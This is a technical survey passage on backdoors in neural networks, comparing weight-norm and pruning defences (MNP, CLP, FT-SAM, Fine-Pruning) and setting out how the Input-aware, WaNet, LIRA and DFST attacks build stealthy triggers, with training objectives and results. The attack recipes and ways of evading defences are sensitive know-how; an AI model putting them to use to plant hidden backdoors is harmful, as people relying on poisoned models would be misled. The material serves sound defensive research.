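Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP), the method of Li, Jiang and Yi, does use clean images to decide which large filters to keep. Its starting point is a filter whose weights divide into a part that serves the clean task and a part that serves the backdoor. If the clean part has norm 0.6 and the backdoor part has norm 0.8, the whole filter has norm √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. On clean images, however, it matters only as much as a filter of norm 0.6. Li, Jiang and Yi write this as

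CLC = C(‖clean part‖) ≤ C(‖whole filter‖),

where CLC is the clean loss change and C is the rising relation between norm and clean importance that they expect from training with weight decay.

In their plots for six attacks, including Input-aware and WaNet, most backdoor filters have larger norms than clean filters with the same clean loss change. This does not mean that backdoor filters have the largest norms in the model, since a filter with a moderate norm can stand out if its clean loss change is small.

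To find such filters, MNP gives each filter k a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, which multiplies all the filter's weights. The masks start at 1 and the weights themselves stay fixed. Training on the clean images then adjusts the masks to minimise

clean loss + λ × Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖,

where ‖wₖ‖ is the l2 norm of the filter and λ is 0.0005. The second term is the weight penalty, which makes a filter more expensive to keep the larger it is.

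A filter of norm 2 adds 0.001 to the penalty. If removing it raises the clean loss by only 0.0002, the total loss falls and training pushes the filter's mask towards 0, but if removing it would raise the clean loss by 0.01, the mask stays high. The penalty thus exposes backdoor filters that are large and have little use on clean images. It tends to keep hybrid filters, which serve both tasks, when removing them would raise the clean loss too much. Because the mask acts on the whole filter, keeping a hybrid filter also keeps its backdoor part.

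The norm also affects how fast a filter's mask falls. If a filter has no effect on the clean loss, the downward push on its mask is proportional to its norm, so the push is twenty times stronger for a norm of 2 than for a norm of 0.1. Li, Jiang and Yi prune only the 30 filters with the lowest masks, so a low-norm filter can escape pruning because its mask falls more slowly.

They report that the weight penalty alone is enough against BadNets and WaNet. For harder attacks, MNP first shrinks the weights used for clean images, and also raises the masks of important clean filters to protect them from pruning.

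MNP and the score of Hashemifar and colleagues use clean data in nearly opposite ways. MNP keeps filters that matter to the clean loss, while the score treats large gradients on clean data as suspicious. The two are not directly comparable, because MNP measures the effect of scaling a whole filter and the score uses only gradients. Still, the disagreement shows that the link between a backdoor filter and its role on clean images is unsettled.

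### How training changes backdoor norms

The same training method can make backdoor weights larger or smaller, depending on the data. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used sharpness-aware minimisation to train models from the start on poisoned data. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the 20% of neurons with the highest TAC had larger weight norms and higher TAC than under ordinary training. Neurons unrelated to the backdoor could become less sensitive to the trigger.

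FT-SAM has the opposite effect because it trains only on clean images. In poisoned data, some images carry the trigger and the attacker's label, so recognising the trigger reliably lowers the model's loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from these images enlarges the backdoor neurons. They also prove that in a two-layer network, under certain conditions, a sharpness-aware step raises a backdoor neuron's response to a poisoned image more than an ordinary step does.

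Sharpness-aware training can make poisoned images in a training set easier to find. One detection method groups images by their internal features. On CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, it found 2.3% of the poisoned images after ordinary training and 98.8% after sharpness-aware training. The share of clean images it wrongly flagged rose from 7.7% to 11.9%.

The norm of backdoor filters depends on the optimiser as well as the trigger. An attacker who supplies a finished model also chooses how to train it, and has no reason to choose a method that makes the backdoor easier to detect.

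The strength of the attack may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found lower TAC values when they poisoned fewer images or used a fainter trigger. If norm rises with TAC, such backdoors should also have smaller weights. Li, Jiang and Yi report that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones at poisoning rates of 1% or less. But Zheng and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on CLP. In their worst result, for the clean-label attack at a rate of 1%, CLP left an attack success rate of only about 10%.

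### Tests since 2025

Some detectors still use weight statistics to find backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, describes detectors that compute these statistics for single channels and for whole layers. Channel-level statistics can catch small deviations that whole-layer statistics would miss.

Newer tests of CLP and FT-SAM are less favourable than the original ones, especially for CLP. Xu, Koffas and colleagues ran both against twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight of the same attacks on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. These are the attack success rates that remained for the eight attacks they tested on both:

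| Attack | CIFAR-10 after CLP | CIFAR-10 after FT-SAM | ImageNet200 after CLP | ImageNet200 after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.02% | 2.84% | 64.86% | 2.21% |
| Blended | 0.54% | 1.73% | 23.38% | 0.39% |
| WaNet | 2.12% | 1.03% | 99.78% | 0.66% |
| Input-aware | 0.74% | 2.87% | 84.49% | 0.68% |
| AdvDoor | 6.13% | 1.23% | 100% | 98.90% |
| Bpp | 1.89% | 1.00% | 2.34% | 1.05% |
| Narcissus | 97.82% | 23.98% | 86.37% | 83.37% |
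| SSDT | 1.20% | 0.60% | 94.00% | 76.00% |

On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the success rate of nine of the twelve attacks to below 10%, including DFST, while FT-SAM cut all twelve to below 24%. CLP failed on Narcissus and on Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, which still succeeded 99.62% of the time. The third exception, BadNets, is surprising because Zheng and colleagues had reported a 1.38% success rate after CLP for the same attack on nearly the same network. The performance of CLP, which detects only outliers, evidently depends heavily on details of the trigger and the training run.

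On ImageNet200, CLP left six of the eight attacks above 60%. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also used a newer architecture, InceptionNeXt, for this dataset, so the results do not separate the effect of the images from that of the network. A different value of u might also have helped, since the best value varied a lot between architectures in the original tests. Even so, CLP's pruning of channels with outlying weights failed against WaNet and Input-aware, while FT-SAM removed both backdoors.

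FT-SAM's failures on ImageNet200 partly fit the objection that some triggers have little to override. AdvDoor uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that push a model towards a wrong answer even without a backdoor, and Narcissus exploits features of the target class. SSDT fits the objection less well. It works only on images from chosen classes and adds terms to the training loss that make triggered and clean images harder to tell apart. Grond, the attack by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, uses a trigger similar to AdvDoor's and also deliberately limits the backdoor weights.

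They also pruned neurons directly by TAC, using their knowledge of the trigger. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, some cut-off removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. This supports the idea that backdoors usually concentrate in a limited set of neurons, but it does not show whether those neurons have large weights.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models, which answer questions about pictures, and found no sign of the backdoor in the size of the weights. It compared the changes that clean and poisoned fine-tuning made to the adapter, the part that connects the image network to the language model. The singular values of a weight change measure how far it stretches inputs along each of its main directions. The two sets of values were nearly identical, but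 the directions differed. Most of the leading directions from poisoned fine-tuning lay within 30 degrees of those from clean fine-tuning, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing it brought the attack success rate to near zero.

Yang and colleagues also adapted CLP to these models. On Qwen3-VL, it left the success rate above 93% for all six attacks, including WaNet. On LLaVA-1.5, success rates ranged from 0.98% to 94.34%. Adapters differ from stacks of convolutional filters, and fine-tuning starts from weights that are already large, so a backdoor may need to add little. The results therefore don't overturn the correlation Zhu and colleagues saw in small image classifiers, but they show that a backdoor can work without larger weight changes than clean training produces.

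## Why a small backdoor filter looks like a redundant one

Magnitude-based defences catch a backdoor filter when its norm is too large given how little it affects ordinary images. If its norm is also small, the filter looks redundant. Networks usually contain many small filters that contribute almost nothing, and a defender without the trigger has no direct way to tell which of them carry a backdoor.

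### Four kinds of filter

Li, Jiang and Yi sort filters by how much their removal hurts the clean task (clean loss change, CLC) and the backdoor (backdoor loss change, BLC). With two thresholds, τ and ε, neither below zero, they divide filters into backdoor, clean, hybrid and redundant ones. They do not write out the inequalities, but their descriptions fit a scheme in which τ is the threshold for BLC and ε the threshold for CLC:

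| | CLC at most ε | CLC above ε |
|---|---|---|
| **BLC above τ** | Backdoor | Hybrid |
| **BLC at most τ** | Redundant | Clean |

Most earlier pruning defences treated each filter as serving either the clean task or the backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi found filters in their backdoored models for which both measures were positive. They explain these hybrids by assuming that each weight in a filter serves only one task, which is a simplification because a single weight can help detect both a wing and a trigger.

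The number of filters that count as redundant depends on the thresholds. Li, Jiang and Yi draw the dividing lines at zero in their plots. With those thresholds, a filter that raises both losses by 0.0001 would count as a hybrid, and hardly any filter would be redundant. With higher thresholds, more filters count as redundant, including some that contribute a little to the backdoor.

Four invented filters show the difficulty, with both thresholds at 0.01:

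| Filter | Norm | CLC | BLC | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.001 | Clean |
| B | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.9 | Hybrid |
| C | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.6 | Backdoor |
| D | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | Redundant |

Measuring BLC requires the trigger, so a defender has only the norm and the CLC:

| Filter | Norm | CLC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.0002 |

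C and D now have identical rows, although one carries the backdoor and the other does nothing. Two real filters would not match exactly, but a small difference in norm or CLC would not show which one responds to the trigger.

Under MNP's weight penalty, whether training keeps a filter can depend on its norm. The penalty is 0.0005 per unit of norm, so keeping filter C adds 0.00015 to the loss. Pruning C would raise the clean loss by more, 0.0002, so training tends to keep it, and D for the same reason. If C had a norm of 1.4, keeping it would add 0.0007, and training would push its mask towards zero.

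### How small filters can carry a strong backdoor

A backdoor can override the features of the true class even with small filters. The network can do this in at least three ways: by spreading the effect over many small filters, by amplifying the signal elsewhere, or by reusing features that the clean task already needs.

The effect of spreading is easiest to calculate in a ReLU network with two layers of weights. Suppose the trigger is an input patch with norm 1 and a filter's weights point in the same direction. The filter's output then equals the norm of its weights, a. If its outgoing weights have norm b, the trigger changes the next layer by a × b, which is the filter's gain.

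When training with weight decay reaches its optimum, a = b for every ReLU unit. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) calls this the neural balance theorem. In a convolutional network, the unit is a whole channel, as *PathProx* (2022) points out. Because a = b, each norm is the square root of the gain. The table below applies this to a total gain of 10, chosen for illustration rather than measured in a real backdoor.

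| Number of aligned filters | Gain of each | Norm of each | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 20 |

The filters in each row have the same direction, and so do their outgoing weights, so their gains add up. A hundred filters with a norm of about 0.32 together have the same effect as one with a norm of 3.16, and weight decay penalises both equally. Shenouda and colleagues explain the general case by showing that, for a balanced network, penalising the squared weights amounts to penalising the sum of the products a × b. Those products are the gains, which total 10 however they are divided among the filters.

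The sum of squared weights rises if the filters point in different directions. A filter at 60 degrees to the trigger responds half as strongly as an aligned one with the same norm, so a set of such filters would need twice the total of a × b, and the sum of squared weights would go from 20 to 40. Weight decay therefore penalises scattered filters more than aligned ones, but it penalises one large filter and a hundred small aligned ones equally. Which of these a network learns depends on its initial weights and how training proceeds.

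There is some evidence that training produces groups of aligned filters. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons and found that under weight decay the neurons gathered around a few common directions. Neurons that share a direction compute proportional outputs, so the group acts as one neuron. However, the network took a single number as input and had only four training examples. It fitted the data within about 450 passes, but its neurons were still becoming more aligned after 16,000. Image classifiers usually train for a few hundred passes, so their filters may never align this closely. Xu, Lin and colleagues also saw weight vectors align in a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, but none of their networks had a backdoor.

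Spreading also makes each filter's BLC misleading. Suppose that in a model with two classes, the gain goes straight into the score of the attacker's class, and the true class starts 6 points ahead. The loss on the backdoor task is then

ln(1 + e^(6 − gain)).

With a gain of 10, the loss is 0.018. If a single filter supplies all of the gain, pruning it raises the loss to 6.00, so its BLC is 5.98. If a hundred filters contribute equally, pruning one lowers the gain to 9.9 and raises the loss to 0.020, so its BLC is about 0.002. All hundred filters therefore count as redundant under the 0.01 threshold used above, although together they make up the entire backdoor. Their individual BLCs add up to only 0.19. The backdoor keeps working until more than 40 of them are pruned.

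A small backdoor filter can look redundant even to a researcher who has the trigger, if they test filters one at a time. Trigger-activated change (TAC) would better separate backdoor filters from redundant ones. Each of the hundred backdoor channels changes by 0.32 when the trigger is present, whereas a filter that plays no part in the backdoor may not change at all.

Moving the amplification elsewhere is simpler, since rescaling can shift it into the next layer's weights or into batch normalisation.

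A backdoor can also reuse clean features. A network that recognises aeroplanes probably has filters that respond to sky or to straight edges. A trigger that produces similar responses pushes the output towards "aeroplane" without a dedicated detector. If existing features supplied 9 of the required gain of 10, a single new filter with a norm of 1 could supply the rest, instead of one with a norm of 3.16.

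Reuse alone produces hybrid filters, which look like clean filters rather than redundant ones. The backdoor may barely change their norms. For example, if a filter's clean part has norm 1.2 and a backdoor part of norm 0.3 is added on separate weights, the combined norm is √(1.44 + 0.09), or about 1.24, which is 3% larger than before. The norms of ordinary filters differ by far more than that.

### Why the defender does not prune every small filter

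A defender who can't tell a small backdoor filter from a redundant one might prune both, since the network can do without the redundant one. This works for one filter but becomes risky for hundreds, because a low CLC shows only that the network can lose that filter while all the others remain.

Clean features can also be spread across many small filters. If a hundred such filters jointly detect wings, each has a CLC close to zero, but pruning all of them leaves the network unable to detect wings. The compression experiments that removed most of the filters in a layer of VGG-16 without loss pruned only one layer at a time, so they do not show that every layer could lose that many at once.

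Pruning the smallest weights may leave the backdoor intact. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a small coloured patch and trained a 20-layer ResNet. They then pruned the smallest weights in repeated rounds, with more training in between. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to those of the full network until about 90% of the weights had been removed. With more than 99% removed, one pruned network had a clean accuracy of 11.38%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, but its ASR was still 94.49%.

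In that network, the clean task depended on the smaller weights more than the backdoor did, which fits the usual view that backdoors have large weights. The experiment is limited evidence about small backdoor filters, because Chen and colleagues pruned single weights instead of whole filters and trained on the poisoned images between rounds, which could restore the backdoor each time. Their main experiments used patch triggers and a clean-label attack, and a backdoor in small filters might disappear sooner. A defender who does not know the attack can't tell which case applies, and would see only the clean accuracy fall.

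Hybrid filters also limit pruning. Pruning filter B in the invented example removes part of the backdoor but raises the clean loss by 0.08. If the backdoor relies on enough hybrids, every step towards removing it lowers clean accuracy, and a defender who protects clean accuracy will stop pruning before the backdoor is gone.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes such a case, a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The defence pruned the neurons that fired least on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. In several tests the attack success rate did not change at all, and the largest drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. *Temporal Poisoning* attributes this to the trigger sharing neurons with the clean task. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the backdoor had its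 own neurons that also fired often on clean inputs.

Pruning by size can even help an attacker. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare a model so that removing its smallest weights activates a backdoor.

### Pruning filters that clean images do not activate

One of the earliest defences does prune filters that look redundant, but it judges them by their activity instead of their weights. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from Gu and colleagues' discovery of neurons that only the trigger activates and turned it into a procedure:

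1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the channels one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean inputs.

"Fine-Pruning" reports roughly three phases of pruning. The defence first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate drops. Finally, it reaches channels that the clean task uses, clean accuracy falls, and the defender stops. Because the defence removes both redundant and backdoor channels, it doesn't have to distinguish between them. It only needs the backdoor channels to be less active on clean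 inputs than the channels that matter to the clean task.

Liu and colleagues tested the pruning steps on three attacks and stopped pruning once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. Pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger. The ASR fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with added noise, and only from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a Post-it note. The traffic-sign attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success and its 35% is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

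The attack success rate dropped sharply only after between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels had been pruned. Removing that many was acceptable because most of them contributed little to clean accuracy, at least in the last layer, which was the only one pruned.

Fine-tuning after pruning brought the ASR down to 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone was enough for faces but left the ASR at 44% for speech and 92% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that a neuron that no clean input activates receives no gradient, so training on clean inputs leaves its weights unchanged. They also built a pruning-aware attack, which confines the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs activate.

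The pruning steps did much worse in a later test by Zhu and colleagues, who tried the two halves of the method separately and together on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. These are the attack success rates for the eight attacks in that comparison:

| Attack | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 97.22% | 1.70% | 0.84% |
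| Blended | 97.71% | 99.31% | 82.22% | 8.32% |
| Input-aware | 98.35% | 99.90% | 65.85% | 10.95% |
| Clean-label | 99.93% | 99.72% | 10.76% | 78.72% |
| LF | 99.06% | 99.78% | 93.89% | 21.32% |
| SIG | 97.87% | 78.57% | 5.74% | 7.06% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 98.53% | 90.04% | 20.27% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 99.84% | 1.26% | 0.66% |

LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger, SIG uses a wave-like signal across the image, and SSBA uses a different faint pattern for each image.

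Pruning alone left the ASR above 97% for seven of the eight attacks and raised it for six of them, while clean accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average. In these models, the backdoor evidently did not depend most on the filters that clean images activated least. The networks, triggers and stopping rules all differed from those of Liu and colleagues, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the different results.

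Pruning before fine-tuning still seems to have helped, since the two together beat fine-tuning alone on six attacks, by a wide margin on four. The benefit may come mostly from the accuracy lost in pruning rather than from the removal of backdoor filters. A model that has just lost 10 points of accuracy has much more to relearn than one that still fits the clean images, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. On the clean-label attack, however, pruning first made the result far worse.

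In tests by Li, Jiang and Yi, Fine-Pruning also did badly against the two attacks they suspect of having small backdoor filters. It left an ASR of 90.52% for LIRA and 80.76% for DFST, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 and 10.0 points respectively. Because Fine-Pruning ranks channels by activity, these failures are not evidence that the filters have small norms. They could equally mean that the backdoor filters in these models are active on clean images.

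### Inactive does not mean small

A filter is inactive on clean images if its channel stays at or near zero for them, whatever its norm. A filter with a norm of 2 that responds only to a checkerboard patch is inactive on photographs without the patch, but it is not small. A filter with a norm of 0.1, followed by a large batch-normalisation scale, can be active on every photograph.

In ordinary training, weight decay links redundancy to small weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a ReLU neuron that no training input activates. Such a neuron gets no gradient from the loss, so only weight decay changes its weights. Its amplitude, the product of the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights, shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the training time, while its direction stays the same. So after long enough training with weight decay, an inactive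 neuron should be small.

The link between inactivity and a small norm does not hold for a backdoor neuron because the training data include triggered images. The neuron fires on those images, and the loss on them keeps its weights from decaying. When the defender later tests it with only clean images, it can be completely inactive and still have a large norm, which is the combination that a magnitude-based defence is designed to detect.

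Further training on clean images with weight decay would eventually shrink such a neuron, but not within an ordinary fine-tuning run. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes over 2,500 images in batches of 256, which is about 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, decay removes 0.0001% of a weight per step, or 0.1% over the whole run. Their optimiser also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and makes the total roughly ten times larger, or about 1%.

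The difference also appears in language models. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazare, veni foras* that dormant neurons can host a backdoor, but that the altered weights are often detectable.

### Redundant neurons as a place for a backdoor

A redundant filter is also a convenient place to put a backdoor, because using it does not disturb the clean task. The most direct evidence comes from federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. One dishonest participant can try to plant a backdoor, but the honest updates in each round counteract it.

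Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrojanDam* that backdoor attacks on redundant neurons succeed because honest participants rarely update those neurons, and so do little to undo the backdoor. They tested this with Neurotoxin, an existing attack in which the attacker finds the weights that training on clean data changes most, then leaves them unchanged when training the backdoor. One attacker took part in every round from round 800. By round 880, a version of the attack that avoided the top 10% of these weights had a backdoor accuracy of 66.4%, more than twice that of ordinary training on poisoned data.

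Dai and colleagues base their defence on the same idea. Before each round, the server trains the shared model on unrelated images with random labels, which puts the redundant neurons to use. Honest participants start from this model, so their updates compete with the backdoor in those neurons.

Neurotoxin uses "redundant" differently from Li, Jiang and Yi, to mean weights that clean training rarely changes, even if they are large. Its result also concerns single weights rather than filters. An attacker who avoids the 10% of weights that clean training changes most can still use the other 90%, which must include many that matter to the clean task. The experiment supports the idea that a backdoor survives better where clean training is less active. It did not measure the norms of the filters that ended up carrying the backdoor, and those norms might have grown large in the process.

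## How dynamic-trigger and latent-trigger attacks are built

Whether a backdoor ends up in small filters depends partly on how the attacker trains the model. Li, Jiang and Yi suspect two attacks, LIRA and DFST, of leaving small backdoor filters. Both are loosely grouped as attacks with "dynamic" or "latent" triggers. If the attackers made filters small on purpose, the objective that training minimises would favour small filters.

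### Two questions about a trigger

A trigger is dynamic if the change to the pixels depends on the image. An attack is latent if the attacker uses the model's internal features, the outputs of its hidden layers, to shape the trigger or the training. An attack can have either of these properties, both or neither.

The fixed patch of BadNets is neither a dynamic nor a latent trigger. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), Yao, Li and colleagues describe Latent Backdoor, which uses a fixed square as its trigger but trains the model so that the internal features of triggered images resemble those of the target class. The Wasserstein backdoor, from *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021) by Doan, Lao and Li, is both dynamic and latent. It computes a new trigger for each image and keeps the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones.

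| | Internal features play no part in the attack | Internal features shape the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trigger on every image** | BadNets | Latent Backdoor |
| **Pixel change depends on the image** | Input-aware, WaNet, LIRA | DFST, Wasserstein backdoor |

DFST fits its category less well than the Wasserstein backdoor does, because it trains its classifier without a penalty on features. The attacker uses the features only to produce extra training images.

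Authors also disagree about what "dynamic" means. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) call a trigger dynamic if the attacker draws it from a preset distribution or from a generator trained together with the model. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) object that such triggers still don't depend on the image.

At the other extreme, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced DFST in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* and defined a "feature space" attack as one where the difference between the triggered and original image is not constant. This definition does not separate DFST from BadNets, because even a stamped patch meets it, since a white patch changes a dark pixel more than a light one. Cheng and colleagues count existing pixel attacks as instances of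 feature space attacks.

These attacks generally don't fit under a single label. Abbasi and colleagues sort backdoors along five independent dimensions and allow an attack to appear under several headings. The input-aware attack, for example, appears under both data poisoning and triggers that the attacker computes at the time of use.

### A trigger that works on only one image

The input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran trains two networks together. One is the classifier F. The other is a generator g, which takes an image x and produces a trigger g(x) for it. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, controls how much of the trigger shows:

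S(x, g(x)) = (1 − m) × x + m × g(x).

The trigger replaces the pixels where m is 1 and leaves those where m is 0 unchanged. The attack was designed to defeat defences that search for one pattern that works on every image.

A generator can easily settle on one pattern for all images, which would turn the attack back into BadNets. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with a diversity loss. For two images x and x′, it equals

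‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

If the images differ by 10 and their triggers by 2, the loss is 5. If the triggers differ by 5 instead, the loss falls to 2. The loss grows without limit as the triggers become identical.

Different triggers could still be interchangeable, so that any of them works on any image. Nguyen and Tran therefore add cross-trigger training, which stamps some images with a trigger made for another image and keeps the correct label. The classifier has to learn that a trigger counts only on its own image. With their settings, the objective is the average over training images of

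0.8 × L(F(x), y) + 0.1 × L(F(S(x, g(x))), t) + 0.1 × L(F(S(x, g(x′))), y) + diversity loss,

where L is the classification loss, y the correct label and t the attacker's target. The three classification terms cover clean images, images with their own trigger and images with the wrong trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the trained model classified 94.65% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 99.32% of triggered ones. It classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger, so the triggers are mostly specific to their images.

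Nguyen and Tran then removed each part in turn. Without cross-trigger training, accuracy on images with the wrong trigger fell to about 10%, which means that a trigger made for one image now worked on others. Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern. A stamped image then appeared in training with both the target label and its correct label, and the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes, with all three figures staying at 10%. Removing both parts left an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor.

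A classifier trained this way has to compare the trigger with the image around it, not just detect a pattern. Nguyen and Tran used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that influence a classifier's output, and found that the highlighted regions spread across the image instead of concentrating on the trigger. They attribute this spread to the need to match the trigger to the image.

### A warp instead of a pattern

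A year later, Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced *WaNet*, an attack whose trigger is a slight, smooth distortion of the whole image rather than an added pattern. The result looks like a picture printed on rubber and stretched unevenly. The attacker picks one distortion at random, called the warping field M, and uses it for every image.

The pixel changes still depend on the image. If a warp shifts the picture left by half a pixel, each new pixel is the average of the old one and its right-hand neighbour. A row of pixels with values 10, 10, 90 and 90 becomes 10, 50, 90 and 90, so the second pixel rises by 40. A row with values 90, 90, 10 and 10 becomes 90, 50, 10 and 10, so the second pixel falls by 40. A row of equal pixels doesn't change. WaNet is therefore dynamic in its effect on the pixels, although the warp itself is fixed.

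Nguyen and Tran first trained models on only clean and warped images. The backdoor worked, but the models had learned small pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself. When Nguyen and Tran tried to reconstruct the trigger from such a model, they got a few scattered points, far smaller than the pattern a clean model yields.

They solved this with what they call noise mode. Some training images get the secret warp plus random distortion and keep their correct label, so traces that any warp leaves are no longer a reliable sign of the target class. If W(x, M) is the image x warped by M, and M′ is the disturbed warp, the objective is the average of

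0.7 × L(F(x), y) + 0.1 × L(F(W(x, M)), t) + 0.2 × L(F(W(x, M′)), y).

Noise mode applies the idea of cross-trigger training to warps instead of patterns, by training the classifier on images that have the wrong warp but the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.55%, while accuracy was 94.15% on clean images and 93.55% on images with the wrong warp. Eight models with different random warps had an average success rate of 99.40%, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of warp.

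People also find the warp hard to see. Nguyen and Tran taught 40 people how each attack works, then asked them to say which of 50 traffic-sign images were genuine. For WaNet, 28.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

### Learning the trigger under a limit on visible change

In WaNet, the attacker fixes the trigger before training, and the classifier learns it. In LIRA, the attacker adjusts the trigger to suit the classifier while the classifier trains. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), who introduced LIRA, describe it as the first attack to learn both, though the input-aware attack also trains its generator and classifier together. LIRA differs mainly in strictly limiting how much any pixel may change.

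A generator g produces faint noise for each image, and the triggered image is x + g(x). The classifier minimises the average of

0.5 × L(F(x), y) + 0.5 × L(F(x + g(x)), t),

while the generator minimises

L(F(x + g(x)), t), provided that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is just over one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file. In a test modelled on WaNet's, 50.4% of people's answers were wrong, about what guessing would give. The attack success rate was still 100% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94%.

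Doan and colleagues compare the training to that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. The comparison is loose because the generator and the classifier here both lower the loss on triggered images, whereas the two networks in a generative adversarial network have opposing objectives. The generator and the classifier conflict only indirectly, because a change that helps the backdoor may reduce accuracy on clean images.

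Training the trigger and the classifier together at every step can be slow or settle on a poor solution, so Doan and colleagues update the trigger only occasionally. On datasets more complex than handwritten digits, the classifier was still less accurate on clean inputs than a normally trained one. They therefore added a second stage that fixes the trigger and trains only the classifier, so the final classifier is paired with a trigger fitted to an earlier version of it.

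*Marksman Backdoor* (2022), by Doan, Lao and Li, extends the method so that the attacker can choose the target class each time, by giving the generator the wanted label along with the image. The generator's objective rewards a larger l2 norm of the trigger, which stops the trigger from shrinking to a few pixels. A separate limit keeps the change to each pixel small.

### DFST and its rounds of detoxification

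DFST, like WaNet's noise mode, addresses a model's tendency to learn a cruder feature that accompanies a subtle trigger. Cheng and colleagues use the look of a sunset photograph as their trigger. When they simply poisoned a model with such images, it learned to respond to a purplish tint. A plain colour filter then worked as a trigger too, and a scanner that examines single neurons could find it.

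WaNet supplies near misses that its designers thought of in advance. DFST instead uses the model's own neurons to find out which crude feature it has learned, then trains the model not to rely on it. The attack proceeds in six steps:

1. Train a generator A that gives any photograph the sunset style.
2. Poison the model with images in this style, labelled as the target class.
3. Find the "compromised" neurons, whose activations rise sharply when an image receives the style.
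4. Train a second generator, G, to produce images that excite those neurons.
5. Add these images, called detoxicants, to the training set with their correct labels, and retrain.
6. Repeat from step 3 until G no longer finds a simple feature, or the computing budget runs out.

The style generator is a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs. One half turns ordinary photographs into sunset-like ones, and the other half turns them back. Two more networks score how much each result looks like a real image from the target collection. Training also penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one converted to sunset and back, so the sunset version must preserve the content.

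Cheng and colleagues find compromised neurons by comparing activations on the original and styled versions of the same images. A channel's activation is the sum of its output map. A neuron counts as compromised only if its activation rises on the styled version by more than both a set fraction of the largest activation in the layer and a set multiple of its own activation on the original image.

Suppose these cut-offs are 20% and twofold, and the largest activation in the layer is 10. A channel that goes from 0.5 to 4 rises by 3.5, which is more than both 2 (20% of 10) and 1 (twice 0.5), so it counts as compromised. A channel that goes from 0.01 to 0.09 grows ninefold, but it doesn't count because its rise of 0.08 is less than 2. The procedure also ignores channels whose activation falls, even though a trigger could work by suppressing the features of the true class.

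The generator G then minimises

−a × (activation of the compromised neuron) + b × (change in the layer's other neurons) − c × (similarity to the original image) + d × (loss for the attacker's label),

where a, b, c and d are positive constants. The resulting image excites the compromised neuron while changing little else, still looks like the original and makes the model give the attacker's answer. It therefore isolates the shortcut that the model has learned.

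During retraining, the classifier in effect minimises a mixture of three ordinary losses:

L(F(x), y), L(F(A(x)), t) and L(F(G(x)), y).

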